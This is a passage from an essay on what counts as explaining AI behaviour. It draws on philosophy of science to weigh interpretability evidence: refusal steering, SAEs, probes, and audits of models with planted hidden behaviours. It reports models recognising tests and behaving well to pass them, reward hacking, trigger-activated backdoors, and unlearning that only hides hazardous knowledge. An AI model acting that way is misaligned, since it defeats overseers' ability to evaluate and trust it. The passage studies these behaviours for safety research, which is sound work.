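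Some mechanists require a great deal of an explanation. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, but it did not specify the molecules responsible. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore calls it a "mechanism sketch". Cheng and colleagues provided at least a sketch for steered refusals by tracing the effect to a small set of connections. A sketch of ordinary refusals would also need an account of what sets s, and evidence that the same connections carry the signal when nobody adds a vector.

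Critics of this view reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens proposes starting with everything that influenced an event, then removing whatever isn't needed to bring it about. The exact angle at which a rock hits a window affects where the pieces land, but not whether the window breaks. Most of a refusal vector's entries make similarly little difference to steering, so their exact values probably don't belong in the explanation either.

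Strevens also refuses to merge causes that work in very different ways. A rock and a sonic boom can each break a window, but "a rock or a sonic boom" isn't a good explanation of a broken window. His test for similarity refers to fundamental physics, so applying it to a network's connections stretches it. If we allow that, the test gives a sensible answer to the problem of rival steering vectors. Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors pointed in quite different directions but acted through largely the same connections, so one explanation can cover all three. Vectors that acted through unrelated connections would need separate explanations.

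### Understanding as a skill or as a grasp of the truth

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a person to understand something. Strevens says it means grasping a correct explanation. Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill, which scientists show when they can use a theory to see roughly what will happen without working out every detail.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009), a chapter in a book De Regt co-edited, also describes understanding as an ability. People who understand a system can make correct inferences about what depends on what. They can show this by controlling the system, predicting it, or explaining it to others. Understanding comes in degrees, so someone who can repair more of a machine's faults understands it better, other things being equal. Someone can operate a device skilfully without being able to say how it works,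 so science also requires people to state what they know.

By this standard, an engineer who knows how strongly to push the refusal vector, and when the push will fail, understands something, but mostly about steering. The engineer might not be able to explain why the model refused the question about locks.

The two views differ most when the engineer's skill rests on a false belief. Suppose the engineer thinks that the model refuses whenever its activation goes far enough in the single direction that represents refusal. That belief is false if several quite different vectors work, as they did for Cheng and colleagues. Strevens allows false simplifications in an explanation as long as they concern things that make no difference to the outcome. The engineer's mistake doesn't matter when explaining why adding v made the model refuse, but it could be serious when predicting whether deleting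 v would leave the model unable to refuse.

In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that a model known to be false can still provide understanding by drawing attention to features it shares with the real thing. The ideal gas model assumes molecules without size, which no real gas has, but it shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Similarly, describing refusal as a single direction might help people see that very different harmful requests lead to refusal through a common signal. That would be real understanding, provided the common signal exists.

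The accounts therefore disagree about a researcher with only the steering results. Woodward would grant a shallow explanation of why the steered model refuses, while a strict mechanist would say the explanation is still missing. De Regt and Ylikoski could credit the researcher with some understanding for being able to predict what steering will do. None of them would accept those results as an explanation of an ordinary refusal.

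### Matching claims to experiments

Interpretability researchers have proposed standards of their own. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. The table applies these levels to refusal. In it, "jailbreak" means a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

| Level | Question about refusal | What an answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
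| Association | Do activations differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers? | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Whether this is how the model normally refuses, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this particular jailbreak, which change would have made the model refuse? | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

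Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Suppose an early layer detects the word "bomb" and writes a 1 in two places. A probe reads one of them, h, and the later layers use only the other. If half the prompts contain the word and the model refuses exactly those, the probability of refusal given h = 1 is 100%, compared with 50% overall. But if a researcher sets h to 1 on every prompt, the model still refuses only half of them. Pearl writes these two probabilities as p(y | h = 1) and p(y | do(h := 1)), where y is refusal and "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it.

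Joshi and colleagues place a feature's automatic label at the level of association, because its score shows only that the label predicts when the feature is active. Steering is an intervention, and it shows that the vector can be used to control refusal. Before claiming that the vector is also a variable in the model's own computation, they would want to see it work on new kinds of input, affect little besides refusal, and combine predictably with other changes. The demand for new kinds of input matches Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply to the triviality theorem.

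They are more pessimistic about the counterfactual level, where they think most claims can't be verified without carefully controlled data. This seems too strong for questions about activations. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything random held fixed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Questions about concepts are harder. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had taken the request to be harmless, a researcher must already know which part of the activation represents harmfulness.

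The available data also limit what anyone can find out. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet near them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", using the masculine form because of one neuron. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men. It would be evidence of bias only if it detects doctors. More sentences like the original ones could not show which it detects, but sentences about female doctors and male nurses could.

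Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they doubt that current work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) meets this standard. The concepts an SAE finds depend on the texts used to train it. In one case they cite, a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. They conclude that an intervention based on such a feature may fail on other kinds of text.

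### Choosing between explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, not, for example, the method that picks words from its output scores. It must also refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. "The model refused because of the refusal vector" can meet every condition except tracing the chain of causes.

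Several explanations may meet all four conditions, so *Evaluating Explanations* ranks them by virtues, which are properties that tend to indicate truth. One is fruitfulness, or how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. Another is simplicity, which has several measures that can disagree. For example, one explanation might refer to Cheng and colleagues' full refusal vector and another to the nine-entry version. Each refers to one vector, so they are equally simple by that count, but the nine-entry vector takes far fewer bits to write down.

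An explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve it. *Evaluating Explanations* expresses this with the score

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that the explanation E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose someone adds an exception to an explanation, such as "the model refuses harmful requests, except in poems", and the exception takes 20 bits to state. If it makes the observed answers 2¹⁰ times more probable, the score falls by 10 bits, so the exception isn't worth adding. If it makes them 2³⁰ times more probable, the score rises by 10 bits, and the original explanation was too easy to improve.

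The measure of unification is less convincing. It compares the joint probability that an explanation gives to several observations with the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose an explanation predicts that the model will treat a request and its French translation alike, refusing both or answering both with equal probability. Each refusal has a probability of 1/2, and so do the two together. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 1/4, so the explanation scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit for connecting them. But an explanation that correctly predicts both refusals with certainty scores log₂(1/1) = 0 bits. The measure therefore can't rank explanations unless it is used with the accuracy score. *Evaluating Explanations* uses many virtues together, and it favours the compact proofs described in the section on modular addition because those proofs take many of these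 virtues into account.

A dispute about whether a network has one correct explanation underlies the search for virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does, and they call it the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. A nerve cell's firing is one step in a mechanism of the brain and also the product of a smaller mechanism inside the cell, and neither level is more real. SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations into coarser or finer features, which many researchers regard as a defect. On Williams and colleagues' view, this may be no worse than having maps at two scales, and the choice between them depends on whether the goal is to control outputs, detect deception or understand how a model generalises.

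### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers can choose what to explain, but argues that once they have chosen, the best explanation is an objective matter, which they have to estimate from data like any other quantity.

The salmon appeared to respond to human emotions because of a statistical mistake that was common at the time. A brain scan consists of many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here and makes even one false positive unlikely.

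Interpretability has a version of this problem that the correction doesn't solve. As the BERT example in the first section showed, a probe on a network with random weights can really do better than guessing. The result is a false discovery only if someone takes it to show what the network learned. The paper therefore recommends running the same method on B randomised versions of the network. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Other controls change only one part of the network or rotate its activations at random, and many need no retraining.

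Since beating a random network is a low bar, the paper goes on to define what a good explanation would achieve. It treats an explanation e as a simple stand-in for the network that answers questions about it. The error of the explanation is

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, the explanation's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are and the average runs over a chosen set of questions q. Several familiar scores fit this pattern.

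| Method | Questions | Possible explanations | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | What property goes with this activation? | Linear functions of the activation | Classification error |
| Search for a circuit | What happens to the output when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Sub-networks | Difference between the output probabilities |
| Interchange interventions | What is the output after this swap? | Ways to match an algorithm to the network | Share of wrong predictions |

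The definition separates four problems that researchers often treat as one. First, the data may be too few or too noisy for a stable estimate, which is the only one of the four problems that more data solves. Second, every available explanation may fit badly. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Fourth, the score may measure something other than what the researcher claims, as when someone cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model computes refusal.

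When several explanations fit, researchers can either restrict the kinds of explanation they will accept or ask more questions about the network. Dropping difficult questions never narrows the choice, because any explanation that answered all the questions perfectly would still fit, and others might then fit too. Preferring virtues such as simplicity doesn't always narrow it either. If the two parallel pathways in the previous section's example mirror each other, an explanation that names only one is as simple as an explanation that names only the other. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that still fit instead of picking one.

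Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are likely to produce different dictionaries, and they propose small changes that make the results more stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. Many features recurred, but a considerable share did not, and longer training reduced the problem without removing it. When the SAEs were trained on a model with random weights, a far smaller share recurred. Recurrence is therefore more informative than automatic interpretability scores, which can be about as high for random networks as for trained ones. Features that failed to recur could still get plausible labels. But recurrence doesn't show that the model uses a feature.

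### Are these standards too strict?

A scientist who studies weather, cells or economies might object that no explanation in those fields would meet this standard. Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that only a being who knew every variable in a causal system could understand it completely. Large networks may be especially hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that their whole approach depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally track only a handful of interacting parts, so even a correct explanation may be too large to give anyone insight.

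The objection is not decisive, because the standards allow approximation. Pressure and temperature explain much of what a gas does, because once they are known, the details of individual molecules add almost nothing. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is in one way a better explanation than any statement about a single chemical in the smoke, since each chemical accounts for only some of the cases. Such explanations omit detail that makes little difference to the question being asked.

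An approximation is useful, rather than a false label, when people know roughly where it holds and how large its errors are. Engineers can rely on Hooke's law because they can find out how far a given spring will stretch. The statement "without the refusal vector, the model complies" can also be a useful approximation. It was wrong for 15% to 20% of the harmful requests in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so its error L is 0.15 to 0.20 on requests like those. Its error on a new kind of jailbreak is unknown, and the error on a rare type of prompt can be large even when the average is small.

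Joshi and colleagues also let the required precision depend on the task. Sorting prompts into two groups requires only a representation in which a flat boundary separates them. Steering may require the right group of dimensions for a concept, and editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work altogether, because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who demands a unique and complete explanation for every purpose, but it doesn't justify leaving out a random control, which often requires little more than running the model again.

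### Why the feeling of understanding is a poor guide

If researchers could tell how well they understood a model, they could still decide for themselves when an approximation is good enough. Experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002 suggest that people are bad at judging their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

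People's ratings of their own understanding dropped sharply once they had tried to explain, and Ylikoski reports that many were surprised by their own ignorance. They judged their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures much more accurately. This illusion of explanatory depth therefore mainly affects knowledge of how things work, which is what a mechanistic explanation is supposed to supply.

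One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel that they also know how the brake lines and pads do it. The label "refusal" can cause the same confusion because it describes what a vector does but not how. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between operating a device and knowing its mechanism. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A successful steering experiment shows how to change a model's behavior, which is easy to mistake for an account of the mechanism.

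Ylikoski argues, as a hypothesis rather than an experimental result, that scientists probably suffer from the same illusion. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations. Scientists also depend on colleagues whose understanding they can't check. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their answers with an expert's, but nobody has the correct explanation of a large language model to compare with. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever a search engine or an AI could tell them. Interpretability researchers are particularly exposed to this because language models write many of their labels, and the labels are fluent whether or not they are right.

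Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers commit to predictions before seeing the results. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would also work as a test. A researcher could write out, step by step, how the model gets from the question about locks to its refusal. Cheng and colleagues' findings would supply some of the later steps, at least for a vector that someone has added, but not the earlier ones, which lead from the words of the question to the value of s.

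## Whether detection and control are enough without an explanation

An engineer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests may not care how a question about locks leads to a refusal. If tests have shown how often a steering vector works, a step-by-step account of how the model works might not change the engineer's decision to use the vector. Two philosophers defended this attitude before most current interpretability tools existed.

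Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability in order to achieve something else, such as making sure an algorithm doesn't discriminate. They can often test for that directly. For example, an auditor can check a hiring model without looking inside it by changing only the applicant's sex and seeing whether the score changes. Krishnan also thought, like Lipton, that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. On this view, treating the lack of interpretability as the problem makes it easy to overlook other solutions.

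Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when knowledge of causes is as patchy as it often is in medicine, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce and verify it. For example, doctors treated pain with aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood.

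### Why two interpretability teams changed course

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar argument from inside the field, explaining why the company's mechanistic interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Neel Nanda, who presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), had earlier led the work on modular addition, which produced one of the most complete explanations of a network so far.

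Progress towards such explanations for large models had disappointed the team. SAEs still reconstructed activations with sizeable errors, and networks often compensated for ablations. Most methods also worked poorly on long written reasoning and on models that act as agents. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to show behaviours worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

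The team therefore recommends choosing a practical goal and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. It advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probes, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. Google DeepMind says it learned this from its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it had judged them by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations, but nobody knew how much a somewhat lower error mattered. Practical tests were more informative. For instance, the team had predicted that probes built from a few readable SAE features would hold up better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

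Its main example of success is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because it recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers built a steering vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple vector. The researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was still very incomplete, but they had learned not to rely on the 0%.

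Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now puts more weight on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who only read what a model writes may catch fewer problems.

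### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and audit tools

Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all need training or labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could do the same jobs without either. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activated them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they promoted. The approach only requires finding a few useful neurons, so it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that most neurons are legible.

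The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. A classifier is therefore the better choice when labelled examples are available, while the neurons are more useful when there is only a description of what to look for.

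The audits used 68 fine-tuned models. Ten were clean, and 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as believing a planted falsehood or giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing how the model had been trained. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the results in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

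| What the auditor could use | Correct audits (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40 |
| Outputs, and steering along the direction that fine-tuning had changed most | 61 |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75 |

The gain from neurons is the 14-point difference between the last two rows, since the second auditor could already intervene inside the model. Three audits of the same model are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 58 than to 174. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, but it could check them against descriptions of each model's training.

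Looking inside a model can help an auditor find behaviour that doesn't appear in its outputs during the audit. One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027. The auditor with neuron readings still identified the behaviour all three times, without needing to know how the year led the model to mention the food.

### A metric in the language of understanding

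Such tools are clearly useful, but critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers will stop asking whether a tool has taught them anything about the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about how a model works and one for whether a chosen number has improved. When a project tries to keep both, improving the number tends to become the only progress that counts. Studying a model's internals also takes more effort than prompting it, so a study that reveals something real but performs worse than prompting may look like a failure.

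yogesh thinks natural language autoencoders may fail on both scoreboards, because nobody can trace a description back to part of an activation and the description may be false. On practical use this is too harsh, since the descriptions helped researchers find the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies.

Success at control is easy to confuse with a correct explanation. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose to measure whether an explanation is correct by whether it can control the output. Strengthening a feature labelled "references to Paris", for example, should make the model mention Paris more. They tested this with ten simple topics, including coffee and chess, on 210 open-ended prompts. The logit lens generally beat SAEs and probes, but the interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked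 better than they did, as it did in AxBench.

These results are informative about control, but the method tests only half of whether a label is correct. The "evil" vector in Qwen made answers more evil, yet it also responded to gloomy text with little evil in it. Bhalla and colleagues count probes as interpretable and steering vectors as an "uninterpretable" baseline, although they add both to the activation in the same way. "Interpretable" here describes how they obtained the vector, which doesn't affect what its success shows about the model.

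A paper's title can overstate its result. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Its summary reports an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking, which accurately describes what a probe finds. "Know" suggests that the model represents its own behaviour as cheating. But a probe could score just as well by detecting something that usually occurs alongside cheating, such as an accessible answer key. Testing the probe on runs in which the model sees the key but solves the task honestly would help distinguish these possibilities.

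Google DeepMind answers part of this criticism well by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and see whether colleagues find it, or derive a prediction from a hypothesis and check it. In one of the team's examples, if refusal depends on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model comply. But Cheng and colleagues controlled refusal with vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so success at this task doesn't show that there is only one such direction. A score is evidence for an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different score.

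Another objection concerns what researchers should work on. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so demanding a practical benefit in advance steers people away from important science. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both could be right, and neither point affects what we can conclude from a good score on a detection task.

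### When a score is not enough

An explanation may add little if an engineer can test a tool on the same kinds of cases it will be used on. It becomes more valuable when the tool will be used on inputs unlike the test data. For example, the probes for harmful requests missed most of those in an unseen collection. London's comparison with medicine is weaker here, because people keep inventing new prompts to get around a model's safety training, whereas diseases don't deliberately evade treatment. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Someone who knew what the detector responded to could predict that failure without observing it first.

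A readable label doesn't provide this kind of knowledge, as the team found when its SAE probes did no better on new data. Still, nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and testingthewaters points out that an early statement of mechanistic interpretability's aims included anticipating safety problems in future models.

A detector may still work after further training, as probes for harmful requests often did when researchers moved them to later versions of a model, and retesting it takes little effort. But if developers train a model until the detector stops reacting, they cannot tell from the detector whether the behaviour has gone or the model now produces it without the signal that the detector picks up.

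The difference matters most when someone uses a tool to rule something out. An auditor who suspects the hidden rule about Israeli food can confirm it by putting 2027 in a prompt, but an auditor who finds nothing has no similar check to run. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor finds 75% of them and never accuses a clean model. Then 925 models pass the audit, and 25 of them, or 2.7%, still have a hidden behaviour. If the behaviours are of an unfamiliar kind that the auditor finds only 10% of the time, 990 models pass and 90 of them, or 9.1%, have one, which is barely below the 10% before the audit. We can't use the 75% figure to determine which case applies, because it comes from behaviours that researchers chose to plant.

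In unlearning, for example, developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge, then take a low score on questions about it as a sign that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models that had undergone unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

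Clues in the wording of the options may account for some of the correct rankings, but other studies also suggest that models retain what they were meant to forget. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. In a 2024 experiment that 新智元 also describes, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which the models could not have worked out from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level.

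Hiding knowledge still has some value, because most users will not get the dangerous answer. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer needs. A company that releases a model's weights, for example, needs the knowledge to be gone, because anyone can then retrain the model.

### What a performance score supports

A score supports a claim about the task that produced it, on inputs like those in the test. Even when a method detects a behaviour, whether it can also control that behaviour needs a separate experiment. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They built a steering direction from questions that Anthropic had used in a successful probe for such models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better,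 but a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

An accurate description of a result names the task and the test. The table gives such a description for four of the results above, next to a claim that would need more evidence.

| Result | What the score supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
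| A probe detects reward hacking | The probe separates cheating from honest work on these test sets | The model knows that it is cheating |
| Steering raises Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour | With this vector subtracted, the model misbehaves in about 8% of these tests | The model would misbehave 8% of the time if it didn't suspect a test |
| Neuron readings help an auditor | The auditor was right in 75% of audits of models with planted behaviours | A model that passes the audit has no hidden behaviour |
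| Unlearning lowers a test score | The model picks the right letter about as often as by guessing | The model no longer has the knowledge |

In the second row, subtracting the vector might cause some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would show how much of the bad behaviour comes from any disturbance of that size.

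Some practical work has to make the claims in the last column. Lindsey says that investigations of incidents, such as attacks by AI models on real computer systems, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can use a detector with a good score to find the right moment in a transcript. To explain why the model acted as it did, they would also have to show that it would have acted differently if the activation they think caused the action had been different.
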